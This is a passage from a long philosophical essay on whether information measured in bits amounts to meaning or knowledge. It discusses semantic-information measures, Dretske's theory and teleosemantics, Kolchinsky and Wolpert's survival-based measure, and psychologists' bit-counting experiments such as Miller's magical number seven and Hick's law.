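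Lundgren keeps the distinction between information and informativeness but requires truth for informativeness rather than for information. Any meaningful statement, true or false, can then be information. A contradiction is information but isn't informative, which resolves the paradox without excluding false information. Others, including D'Alfonso (2011) in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, measure information by truthlikeness, which allows a false statement to carry some information.

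De Medeiros challenges Floridi's answer that any information in a false statement comes from a true part of it. The ideal gas model is false of every actual gas, but physicists cannot separate a true part from a false part and use only the true one. The objections to truth as a general requirement are strong, though a theory of knowledge may still need a notion of information that implies truth. The charge of equivocation does not depend on this dispute, because "Ann is young" has to mean something before anyone can ask whether it is true.

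### Two proposals from 2025

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, accepts the truth requirement for the sake of argument but argues that Floridi's measure violates his own conditions. If someone describes all three inhabitants as old when all three are young, every atomic sentence is wrong, so the distance is −3/3 = −1 and the informativeness is 0. But the conditions reserve −1 for contradictions, and this description could have been true.

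A contradiction cannot be wrong in every part. Exactly one half of "Ann is young and Ann is not young" is false, which gives a distance of −1/2 and an informativeness of 0.75, the same as for the true statement "Ann is young". Floridi can reply that he intended the error formula only for statements that could have been true, and that he assigns −1 to contradictions directly. But then, as de Medeiros observes, he has stipulated that contradictions have zero informativeness, not derived it. The reply also doesn't address the description that gets everyone's age wrong.

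Coghill's replacement puts vagueness and falsehood on separate axes. He counts the states in which a true statement is true, or in which a false statement is false, then subtracts 1 and divides by the total number of states minus 1. Informativeness is 1 minus the square of that fraction. In the census, a tautology is true in all eight states and a contradiction is false in all eight, so both get 1 − (7/7)² = 0, this time by calculation.

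The drawback is that a statement and its negation always get the same score. If all three people are young, "all three are young" scores 1, but so does "at least one is old", which is false and rules out only the actual state. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Someone who knows which guard is the liar can learn as much from a lie as from a true answer. The same holds for the line that reverses every yes and no. But someone who doesn't know that a statement is false will be misled by it. Coghill's score therefore reflects what someone could work out from a statement together with its truth value, rather than from the statement alone.

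Chenguang Lu's *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* keeps Shannon's theory and adds a truth function for each sentence or label, which gives how true it is of each possible case, from 0 to 1. "Adult" is fully true of anyone aged 18 or over, while "elderly" becomes true gradually. The information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the label's truth in the actual case divided by its average truth across all cases, weighted by how often each occurs. If three-quarters of a town's residents are adults, correctly calling someone an adult gives log₂ (1/0.75), or 0.42 bits. If a label is true of a person only to degree 0.2 but has an average truth of 0.4, it gives −1 bit, and the negative value means that the label is misleading. A tautology gives 0 bits, and the formula is undefined for a contradiction because it would require dividing zero by zero.

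Lu shows how to estimate truth functions from samples by comparing a case's frequency among labelled cases with its frequency overall. Statistics alone do not supply the meaning, because the same calculation would produce a "truth function" for any two things that go together. Wet pavements go with rain, for example, but a wet pavement is not a statement that it has rained. The method recovers what "elderly" means only if people already use the word to describe ages, and mostly use it correctly.

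### What the measures take for granted

Both inf and Lu's measure are in bits, and both depend on what sentences mean, so a quantity can concern meaning even if its unit is the bit. But the number of bits is not itself the meaning. "Ann is young" and "Ann is old" have 1 bit each, yet they contradict each other. They exclude different states, and one has to know what the sentences mean to work out which states those are.

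Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged at the start that their theory presupposes a language. Floridi's definition requires data to be meaningful, and an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this as complying with the meanings of the chosen system, code or language. De Medeiros argues that even the requirement that data be well formed depends on such a system. The Voynich Manuscript, an undeciphered illustrated book, has symbols whose statistics resemble those of a language, but nobody can tell which strings are well formed without knowing what system, if any, produced them. De Medeiros concludes that the definition describes the parts of a system "already operating semantically" without explaining how the system came to operate that way. Scarantino and Piccinini likewise accept that information of the bus-bell kind needs explaining as much as meaning does.

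Adriaans (2010), in *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information*, holds that modern information theory can itself reconstruct truth, knowledge and meaning, so no separate semantic concept is necessary. If this is right, it would answer the charge of pseudoscience. The semantic measures do not answer it, because they start from sentences that already have an interpretation. To that extent, anyone who uses them concedes the critics' main point that a statistical fact about signals does not by itself establish that the signals mean anything.

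The concession becomes clear when inf replaces mutual information in the argument the critics attack. The first premise, that a system carries n bits, now means that the system contains statements that exclude possible states. This makes the step from bits to content trivial, but the first premise becomes much harder to establish. The step to knowledge remains invalid, for the same reason as with the railway timetable. Suppose a researcher finds that eight patterns of brain activity correspond one to one with eight equally likely scenes. The patterns and scenes share 3 bits of mutual information. To credit a pattern with 3 bits of inf, the researcher would also have to show that it rules out the other seven scenes, meaning that the brain would be misrepresenting the scene if the pattern occurred when one of those seven was present.

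## From correlation to knowledge and meaning

Attributing content to a pattern of brain activity requires a bridge principle, a premise that specifies when a statistical dependence amounts to knowing or meaning something. Under the simplest candidate, knowing about a thing is just being correlated with it, provided the correlation came about through cause and effect.

### Beliefs as correlated states

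Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, develops this idea in *What is Evidence?* Light bounces off an untied shoelace, enters an eye and starts a chain of events that ends in the belief that the shoelace is untied. Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event "entangled" with what someone wants to know, meaning that cause and effect have left the two in correlated states. Technically, the two must have mutual information, relative to the person's current uncertainty. A machine that beeps for every lottery number, winning or losing, gives no evidence about which numbers win. A photograph of the shoelace can be evidence, but a rock next to the shoelace can't, because the light hardly changes the rock. If someone's eyes and brain work properly, their beliefs are also correlated with the facts, so other people can use those beliefs as evidence.

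Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, looks for a basis for this in physics. According to Liouville's theorem, the volume of a closed system's possible states stays constant over time. In a simplified world with a countable number of states, this means that two different starting states never lead to the same end state. Suppose that a glass of water Y and an observer M each have four equally likely states. If M's state always matches Y's, only four joint states are possible, and the laws of physics allow a process that works like this:

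| Before | After |
|---|---|
| M1, Y1 | M1, Y1 |
| M2, Y2 | M2, Y1 |
| M3, Y3 | M3, Y1 |
| M4, Y4 | M4, Y1 |

The water always ends in state Y1, so its entropy falls from 2 bits to 0 and it cools. The mutual information also falls from 2 bits to 0, while the joint entropy stays at 2 bits. An observer whose state was unrelated to the water's could not do this, because sixteen possible joint states would have to fit into four. If an observer could get into a matching state without interacting with the water, they could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes on blind faith. Yudkowsky concludes that forming accurate beliefs requires observation, and that observation takes thermodynamic work.

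This is a good argument that reliable knowledge of physical facts requires correlation. It doesn't show that correlation is sufficient for knowledge, and the essay's central claim is only that M must correlate with Y to represent Y accurately. *What is Evidence?* is less careful when it treats "my belief is not entangled with reality" as meaning "my belief is not accurate", since a stopped clock is sometimes right without being correlated with the time. A person who believes their shoelaces are tied exactly when they are untied shares a full bit with the shoelaces but is always wrong, like the line that reverses every yes and no. An observer with its four states swapped around could cool the water just as well, so the physics doesn't determine which state of M stands for which state of Y.

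Like Carnap and Bar-Hillel, Yudkowsky sets logical truths aside, noting that his argument applies only to minds that already know all of them.

### Footage and maps

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) began a series of posts on what it would take for correlation to be knowledge. Flint asks how to test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system. The region need not resemble what the knowledge is about, since a computer can store a map as zeros and ones. Flint therefore considers whether the mutual information between the region and its surroundings is increasing, with probabilities taken from many runs of the system.

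In his main example, a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and records its position. Over many runs, with the object in different places, the computer's memory becomes correlated with the position, however the computer encodes it. But the light that enters the camera also strikes the computer's case, where it can excite electrons and break chemical bonds. At the microscopic level, the case may have as much mutual information about the object as the memory does. Yudkowsky says that a rock will not be "detectably different" depending on the state of the shoelaces, but mutual information includes differences that nobody could detect.

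One commenter replied that the marks on the case also depend on many other things, which could make them useless as a record. Let A be whether the object is on the left or right, let B be an unrelated coin toss, and suppose the mark C shows only whether A and B match. Then C has no mutual information with A. The reply is right about the object alone, but C still shares 1 bit with A and B together. If the coin toss is also part of the surroundings, the case still passes Flint's test.

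Flint next tries counting only what he calls a digital abstraction layer, which groups microscopic states, for example into the "high" and "low" states of a memory cell, so that the current group predicts the next one. The computer's memory has such a layer, unlike the marks on its case. But a computer that merely records all its camera footage also passes this test, and does so better than one that turns its footage into a map.

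The data-processing inequality explains why. Suppose a chair is in one of sixteen equally likely squares of a room, and the footage also captures 10,000 unrelated bits about dust, shadows and carpet fibres. The footage has 10,004 bits about the room. A program that works out the chair's square and deletes the footage leaves a map with 4 bits. Measured by mutual information, making the map destroyed almost all of the knowledge. Counting only information about the chair doesn't help, because the footage already had those 4 bits and no processing can add to them. Yet a robot can steer by the map immediately, while a robot with only the footage must first find the chair. Flint remarks that he would be mildly concerned to learn that his robot vacuum stored its sensor data, but much more concerned if it were using the data to derive sophisticated models of human psychology.

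Self-knowledge causes a similar problem. Any object's mutual information with itself equals its entropy, so a rock is a perfect map of itself, and a computer that draws a diagram of its own processor gains nothing by this measure. Flint thought abstraction layers solved this. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* pointed out that the high-level states are a function of the low-level ones, so their mutual information is just the entropy of the high-level states. Flint conceded the point.

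His last candidate is that knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become better suited to its particular environment. As a counterexample, he imagines a ship that sinks after its crew have mapped a coastline but before anyone uses the map. It seems that the crew knew the coastline and that their knowledge was lost with them. The physicist Donald MacKay had earlier held that understanding a message changes what someone would be ready to do if the circumstances arose, whether or not they ever do, as Winning and Bechtel (2016) explain in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*. This covers the crew, who were ready to steer around the rocks. But readiness to act well depends on having goals, which mutual information does not involve.

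Another commenter defended the original definition, arguing that research should start with a basic notion of knowledge and build richer ones on it. In the basic notion, an object "knows about" something whenever the two share mutual information. The commenter said that an object has "tacit knowledge" if it can take part successfully in a pattern, as a screw does when it fits a threaded hole, and that information is accessible relative to a goal if it improves the object's ability to reach that goal. The commenter jokingly called the starting point "little baby panpsychism" but did not claim that rocks have experiences.

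This proposal avoids equivocation because it openly gives "know" a new and very weak sense. In that sense, to say that a rock knows about passing traffic is only to say that the two are correlated. Only the notions of accessibility and goals, which the commenter adds later, would separate the map from the footage. Flint said he too had come to think that knowledge has much to do with usefulness for a goal, and asked how to define a goal in physical terms.

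### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske had taken a different route in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He wanted to specify what information a signal carries, and Shannon's averages cannot do this. As he observes in a summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), there is no meaningful average of the news that one's grandmother had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. What he took from communication theory was the conditional probabilities from which it calculates its averages. In his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

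P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability of petrol is exactly 1. The role of k is clearest in a chess example. If a player learns that the opponent's knight is not on one square, and already knows that it could otherwise have moved to only one other, the same signal carries the information that it is on that other square. Someone without this background learns only where the knight is not.

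The dependence must also come from a law of nature. If two telephones always ring at the same time by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in, but not about a room next door that happens to be equally warm, because it would have read the same if the other room had been colder. This requirement makes information selective, somewhat as thought is. If all the spheres in one place happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic.

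Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 91% likely that a ball is red and 91% likely that it is large, but if these are independent, only 83% likely that it is both. The signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, information could be lost along a chain of signals even though every link passed it on, because a chain of two links that are each 91% reliable may be only about 83% reliable. This would break what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

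In *Probability and information*, Suppes replied that this standard removes Dretske from "the real world of experience". Real particle counters always give some false alarms and miss some particles, and physicists report their measurements with standard errors. It would be absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information. Suppes also expects information to decay along a chain and thinks a theory should allow for this.

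Shannon's mathematics supports Suppes on the second point, since joining two noisy yes/no lines end to end loses only a little of the information. Dretske's definition requires certainty, so even one such line never carries the information that the sender sent "yes", because a received "yes" makes this only 99% likely. This supports Timpson's complaint that the two notions have little to do with each other. Dretske answers that some possibilities, such as far-fetched ones, are not relevant alternatives and should not count. But then the amount of information in the world will depend on who is asking, unless there is an objective rule for which possibilities to ignore.

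Dretske avoids the crude inference that anything carrying information has a mind. He defines knowledge as belief produced by information, so a fuel gauge, which has no beliefs, carries information but knows nothing. He therefore has to explain what a belief is.

### The problem of error

On Dretske's account, information cannot be false. If a petrol gauge is stuck at "half full" and the tank is empty, the reading does not make it certain that there is petrol, so it does not carry the information that there is any. Dretske welcomed this result because, like Floridi, he held that false information is not information. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries.

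In 1981 he appealed to learning. A child learning to recognise dogs develops an internal state that occurs when dogs are present, and the state thereby acquires the function of carrying the information that a dog is present. If a fox later triggers it, the state keeps its content but fails to perform that function, and the child has a false belief.

This raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A fox walking past during the lessons would have triggered the state too, so the state reliably indicated "dog or fox" all along. If this is its content, the child makes no mistake when a fox triggers it. Adding up the correlations doesn't help, because the cases we want to call errors are among them. Some further fact has to determine which causes are the right ones.

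The philosopher Ruth Millikan found such a fact in biology in 1984, and Winning and Bechtel recount that Dretske later moved to a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. Similarly, a signal can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it.

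Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), the philosopher David Papineau applies this distinction to a monkey that gives an alarm call and the monkeys that respond to it. The call's content depends on the consumers, because it is the condition under which their response would be appropriate.

As a result, a signal can have a definite content even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that a leopard is nearby 1% of the time, and that a monkey calls on 90% of those occasions but also on 5% of the others. Then only 15% of calls come when there is a leopard. Hearing whether the monkey calls gives only about 0.03 bits about leopards on average, and by Dretske's 1981 definition a call never carries the information that a leopard is near. But if monkeys evolved to run for the trees when they hear the call because this sometimes saved them from leopards,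 the call means "leopard", even though 85% of calls are false. The call's meaning depends on why the response evolved, which can't be determined from the number of bits.

This is a proper bridge principle because natural selection can explain why a response spread without assuming that anything already has meaning. Dretske argued in 2009 that an animal can be sick, injured or defective whatever anyone thinks, so natural systems are subject to some standards that do not depend on human interests.

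The main objection, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are not precise enough to settle content. A frog snaps at small dark dots because in the past they were usually flies. Its brain state might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark dot", since the three went together and selection favoured responding to all of them. If it means "dot", a frog that snaps at a lead pellet makes no error. Millikan's emphasis on the consumer supports "food", since the snap benefited earlier frogs only when it got them food. Theories that focus on the producer, which detects dots, tend to give a different answer. Function therefore makes error possible, but supporters of these theories disagree about which cases are errors.

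### Swampman

If content depends on evolution or learning, two physically identical brains could differ in what they think. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy, Swampman, has never learned anything and has no ancestors, so none of his parts has a function in Millikan's sense. Theories like hers imply that he has no beliefs, even though he walks and talks as the original person would.

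The case also separates correlation from function. Light affects Swampman's eyes in the normal way, so within moments his brain states are as correlated with his surroundings as anyone's. If he is thinking about the bus coming towards him, then content does not require the right history.

Supporters can accept that Swampman has no beliefs at first, because some properties do depend on history. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if another burn looks identical. On this view, the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is just a habit formed by meeting ordinary people, all of whom have a history. This is hard to accept because content normally seems to explain behaviour. A person jumps out of the way because they believe a bus is coming, and Swampman jumps in exactly the same way, for the same physical reasons. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*,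 says that function-based theories have an advantage in explaining error but are controversial because they make present thoughts depend on the past.

### Counting the bits that matter

Swampman is imaginary, but the same question arises for newly designed organisms and the first living cells, which have no history of selection behind them. Partly for this reason, *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information without referring to the past. Under this definition, semantic information is the part of a system's correlation with its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. The paper's method has five steps.

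1. Choose a system X, an environment Y, a period of time and the starting probabilities p(x, y).
2. Choose a viability function V that measures how far the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's state, because organisms can stay alive only in a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their matter.
3. Scramble the correlation completely by replacing p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). The system and the environment each keep their own probabilities but no longer share any bits. Let both run forward under the same laws as before. The resulting drop in V is the value of the information.
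4. Scramble the correlation partially, in every way that makes the system unable to tell certain states of the environment apart.
5. Among the scramblings that leave V unchanged, find the one that preserves the fewest bits. That number is the amount of semantic information.

Swapping rocks between fields makes no difference to how many still exist a year later, so rocks have almost no semantic information about their fields. Hurricanes would also last about as long if moved to other warm seas. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if moved to a random part of the forest.

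The measure can also separate useful bits from useless ones. If an animal has 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to its survival, it has 1,001 bits of mutual information but only 1 bit of semantic information.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, with exact information about where the food is. It walks towards its target and eats if it comes within one place of the food. Viability here is the chance of reaching the food, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

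| What the agent can still tell apart | Bits preserved | Chance of reaching the food |
|---|---|---|
| All five places | 2.32 | 100% |
| Place 1, places 2–4, place 5 | 1.37 | 100% |
| Places 1–2, places 3–5 | 0.97 | 93% |
| Nothing | 0 | 76% |

The agent begins with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits. Food at place 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the agent loses nothing by confusing these three places. It needs to distinguish only three cases, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whose entropy is 1.37 bits. In the third row, the agent can miss food at place 5, because one time in three it heads for place 3 instead. With no information, it still gets the food every time the food is in the middle three places and two times in five when the food is at either end, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. So 1.37 of the 2.32 bits, or about 59%, are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, using entropy as their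 viability function, get the same 1.37 bits.

They also compare the value of information with the work needed to acquire it. Acquiring 1 bit takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a hamburger that provides a million joules is in one of two places, and there is time to visit only one, knowing which place to visit provides an extra half a million joules on average. The small amount of work needed to acquire a bit is therefore no guide to its value to the system.

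Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager that moves about a plane, burns fuel and turns towards any food it detects. They added noise to its sense of direction and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Its expected lifetime hardly changed at first, then fell sharply once the noise passed a threshold. The threshold depends only on how far the forager can sense, R, and how close it must come to collect the food, r:

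threshold = log₂ (π / arcsin(r/R)) bits.

If the forager can sense twice as far as it can reach, arcsin(1/2) = π/6 and the threshold is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per sighting. This corresponds to an error of at most 30 degrees either way, the limit within which the forager is sure to pass close enough to food at the edge of its sensing range. The formula gave the right threshold for several search strategies, so the measure can yield precise predictions.

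The simulation also reveals a difficulty with the definition. Even small errors make the forager's path slightly longer, so its lifetime drops a little even before the threshold. If viability has to remain exactly the same, every bit is semantic, and perfect information about a direction has infinitely many bits. Sowinski and colleagues' threshold marks where the losses become serious, which is a sensible cutoff but not quite the one step 5 requires.

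### Survival value and meaning

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure meets some conditions for a theory of meaning that mutual information does not meet. It is asymmetric, because a bacterium's survival depends on its information about the surrounding fluid, while the fluid does not depend in any comparable way on information about the bacterium. The measure also gives a principled reason to disregard the marks light leaves on a computer's case, if scrambling them doesn't change how long the computer lasts.

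Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory has more trouble with error. They say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But the mutant's sensor may be correct and only its response wrong. The measure also doesn't identify particular mistakes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the content of a state as the probabilities of the different environments given that state, after irrelevant correlations are removed. If a frog's state occurs with flies 90% of the time and with pellets 10% of the time, and the difference matters to the frog, its content is "90% fly, 10% pellet", which isn't false when the frog sees a pellet. This is the disjunction problem again, and Millikan's theory handles it better.

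The result also depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from within the system, unlike a goal assigned by an outsider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously write that the scientist determines the viability function, though they hope to derive it objectively one day. They measure viability by low entropy, which has the odd result that a rhinoceros that turned into a human would count as having survived. Later papers change the standard. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) lets the standard be achieving a goal instead of continuing to exist, and a drug delivery system's goal comes from its designers. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops viability entirely and looks at how scrambling changes the system's future path. The resulting measure is more general, but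 it measures causal influence, which a thermostat's wiring has as much as a thought does.

Even with survival as the standard, a system that clearly knows nothing can have semantic information. Suppose a museum keeps ice sculptures in a freezer and an equal number of marble ones in a warm gallery. Each sculpture's material shares 1 bit with the temperature around it. If someone scrambles this correlation, half of the ice sculptures melt. By the definition, the sculptures have 1 bit of semantic information about the temperature, although they don't sense anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could answer with a second version of their measure, which counts only information that a system picks up from its environment over time. The sculptures pick up none, so they would score zero. This suggests that the second version comes closer to knowledge than the one in the five steps.

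Conversely, much of what people know makes no difference to how long they live. Someone who knows that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 would probably survive just as long if they believed it was 1067. The measure would then give this knowledge zero bits, however well the person understands it. Sowinski and colleagues say they use "meaning" only in its most basic sense, as relevance to an agent's continued existence. In that sense, a bacterium's information about food is meaningful to it. But a theory of what a sentence about 1066 means would need another bridge principle, because the sentence's truth doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits from believing it.

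## Measuring human thought and behaviour in bits

A person who hears a sentence has to tell its words apart, whatever the sentence means. Psychologists can measure how well people do such things, and since the early 1950s some have done so in bits. Shannon wrote in "The Bandwagon" that applying his theory to people would take experiments, and these measurements were among the first.

### The listener as a channel

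George Miller took up information theory at Harvard in his doctoral research on radio jamming, according to *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*. His 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven* compared several laboratories' experiments on "absolute judgement", in which a person hears, sees or tastes one thing at a time and has to identify it from a known set.

Pollack ran one of these experiments with pure tones. In this kind of study, the tones are numbered, and the listener hears one at a time and tries to give its number. The experimenter tabulates how often each answer followed each tone and uses the table to calculate the mutual information between tones and answers, which Miller called the transmitted information. Eight equally likely tones supply log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a listener can always place a tone within a pair of neighbours but has to guess between the two, 1 bit of uncertainty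 remains and the transmitted information is 2 bits.

Pollack's listeners never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. Going from 2 tones to 14 raised the input from 1 bit to 3.8 bits, but the transmitted information levelled off at about 2.5 bits. A listener who sorted every tone correctly into one of about six classes would transmit the same amount, since 2^2.5 is about 5.7. Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of 20 made little difference. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not identify all ten in a single series.

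Other senses gave similar results:

| What people judged | Capacity | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 bits | about 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 bits | about 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 bits | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 bits | 9 or 10 |

When two properties of a sound varied at once, listeners conveyed more information than with either alone, but less than the sum of the two. Pitch and loudness together gave 3.1 bits, compared with a sum of 4.8. With six properties varying, listeners reached 7.2 bits, or about 150 classes. Miller noted that people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, and admitted that he could not explain this.

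Measuring in bits let Miller compare decibels with salt concentrations and give partial credit for near misses, though "about six tones" conveys nearly as much as "2.5 bits". Neither use depends on the everyday sense of "information". Miller told readers to understand "variance" wherever he wrote "amount of information", and "covariance" or "correlation" wherever he wrote "amount of transmitted information". Variance is not an exact substitute, since a set of colour names has an entropy but no variance until someone turns the names into numbers. Still, his results on judgement hold when statistical terms replace "information".

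### Reaction times

In 1952 Hick had applied the theory to speed. A person watched a set of lamps, and each time one lit up had to press the matching key. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the result, now called Hick's law, which is that reaction time rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of choices n:

reaction time = a + b log₂ n.

Here a is a fixed delay and b is the extra time for each bit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. Each doubling of the number of lamps, from two to four or from four to eight, then adds about 0.2 seconds. Fitts extended the approach to movement. He expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits, divided that by the time people took, and found that the resulting rate stayed roughly constant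 across a range of conditions.

Hick's law makes a testable prediction, and later experiments found exceptions to it. Donald Laming, who wrote a book in 1968 explaining reaction times by information theory, later concluded, "This idea does not work", and called some of his unpublished results "hopeless" for the idea.

### Bits and chunks

Miller also tested whether the number of bits limits immediate memory, the ability to repeat a list straight after hearing it. People can repeat about seven random decimal digits. Each digit has about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so the list has about 23. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people could repeat about 23 binary digits, at 1 bit each, but only two or three words from a vocabulary of 1,000, at about 10 bits each.

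Hayes tried this by reading lists aloud at one item a second. The spans below are approximate:

| Items | Bits per item | Span if memory held 23 bits | Actual span | Bits actually recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | 5 | 50 |

The number of items people could recall fell by less than half from binary digits to words, while the number of bits rose more than fivefold. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and got essentially the same result. Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgement, but the number of items, which he called "chunks", limits immediate memory.

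A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as one unit. A beginner in Morse code hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and eventually whole words. Sidney Smith trained himself to hear binary digits in groups of three and rename each group as a single digit, so that 101 became 5 and 100 became 4. He could remember 12 of the new digits, which gave him 36 binary digits. With groups of four or five he reached about 40, more than four times the usual span.

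The paper therefore supports both sides of the argument about information. Defenders can point out that the bit was useful in the experiments on judgement, and that the prediction about memory was precise enough for Hayes to refute. But critics can reply that the bits in a word depend on how many other words the experimenter might have read out, whereas what people remember depends mainly on which patterns they already know. "Dog" has about 10 bits if it comes from a list of 1,000 words and 1 bit if it comes from a list of two, but it is one familiar word either way.

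Chunks are less clearly defined than bits. Miller conceded that nobody was very definite about what counts as a chunk, since five short words could also be counted as 15 speech sounds. If a psychologist counts chunks only by how much a person recalls, no result could disprove the claim that memory holds a certain number of them. Testing the claim requires separate evidence of how the person groups the material, such as the training that Smith gave himself.

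### Why psychologists stopped counting bits

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce attended a seminar on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1950s. After Shannon's death in 2001, he asked why so little of the theory remained in psychology. His main answer was that Shannon's theory treats the possible messages as interchangeable. An engineer can swap the codes for two messages without affecting the theory, but the stimuli psychologists study are related to each other. One tone is higher than another, and words resemble or suggest other words.

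The number of bits doesn't show which of the eight tones a listener confuses. Suppose one listener confuses each tone with its neighbour, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, while another confuses 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8. Both transmit exactly 2 bits, although the first listener's mistakes are ordinary and the second's would be very surprising to a psychologist. Luce added that a person's answer depends on the previous tone and the answer to it, and that this dependence is strong when the two tones are close together and nearly vanishes when they are far apart. The number of bits doesn't record this dependence either, and a theory of hearing has to explain both patterns. Luce made an exception for experiments with only two stimuli, where the structure of the stimuli largely doesn't matter.

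Laming's objection was more technical. Shannon's capacity theorem, which makes capacity so important to engineers, guarantees almost error-free messages only when the sender encodes very long strings together, but a listener in an experiment has to name each tone separately. The 2.5 bits therefore summarise the listener's answers well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect faultless performance at that level. Laming also points out in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* that there are several information functions, and that the choice between them depends on the question. Even so, unlike Luce, he remained hopeful that information theory could help researchers study the brain without modelling its machinery.

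Susswein goes further and accuses Miller of "gross distortions" of Shannon's concepts, arguing that Miller mixed Shannon's mathematics with Weaver's and Wiener's speculations about minds. The thesis distinguishes capacity per unit of time from capacity per judgement. This is a weak ground for complaint, because Shannon's theory allows both. The noisy yes/no line, for example, has a capacity of 0.919 bits per symbol, or 919 bits a second. The thesis also distinguishes a person, who can know things, from a mere medium. This distinction matters more, because a listener recognises a tone that a telephone line only passes on.

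Miller was careful about this when describing the experiments, writing only of what would happen "if" an observer were a reasonable kind of communication system. He was less careful at the end, where he wrote that the two spans severely limit "the amount of information that we are able to receive, process, and remember." For memory, this is false if "information" means bits, as Hayes's results and Smith's 40 digits show, but plausible if it means roughly what people learn. The experiments do not depend on that sentence, but it is the kind of slip that critics have in mind.

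Psychologists kept the word "information" after they stopped measuring it in bits. Donald Broadbent used the idea of channels and filters to explain how people follow one conversation but switch to another when they hear their own name. The name catches their attention because it refers to them, and Shannon's theory leaves out what words refer to. In the 1967 book that gave cognitive psychology its name, Ulric Neisser asked what the mind transforms and answered, "Information is what is transformed." Luce observed that psychologists had moved almost seamlessly to "information-processing models" in which information theory plays no role.

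John Pierce had already complained in 1961 that much of this literature merely attached new terms to "old and vague ideas", as if they would clarify the ideas by "sympathetic magic" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *information theory and psychology*, 2016). That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Shannon as the authority for a theory that no longer uses his measure, but it doesn't apply to the theory's experiments, whose quality doesn't depend on what the theory is called. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a 2018 review, reports that Lee Cronbach also warned psychologists against applying information theory indiscriminately, but finds that more systematic accounts of cognition have since made it useful again.

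### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, have revived the old measurements on a larger scale. They collected data on typing, speech, video games and memory contests, and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute. Counting five characters to a word and 1 bit to a character gives

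2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

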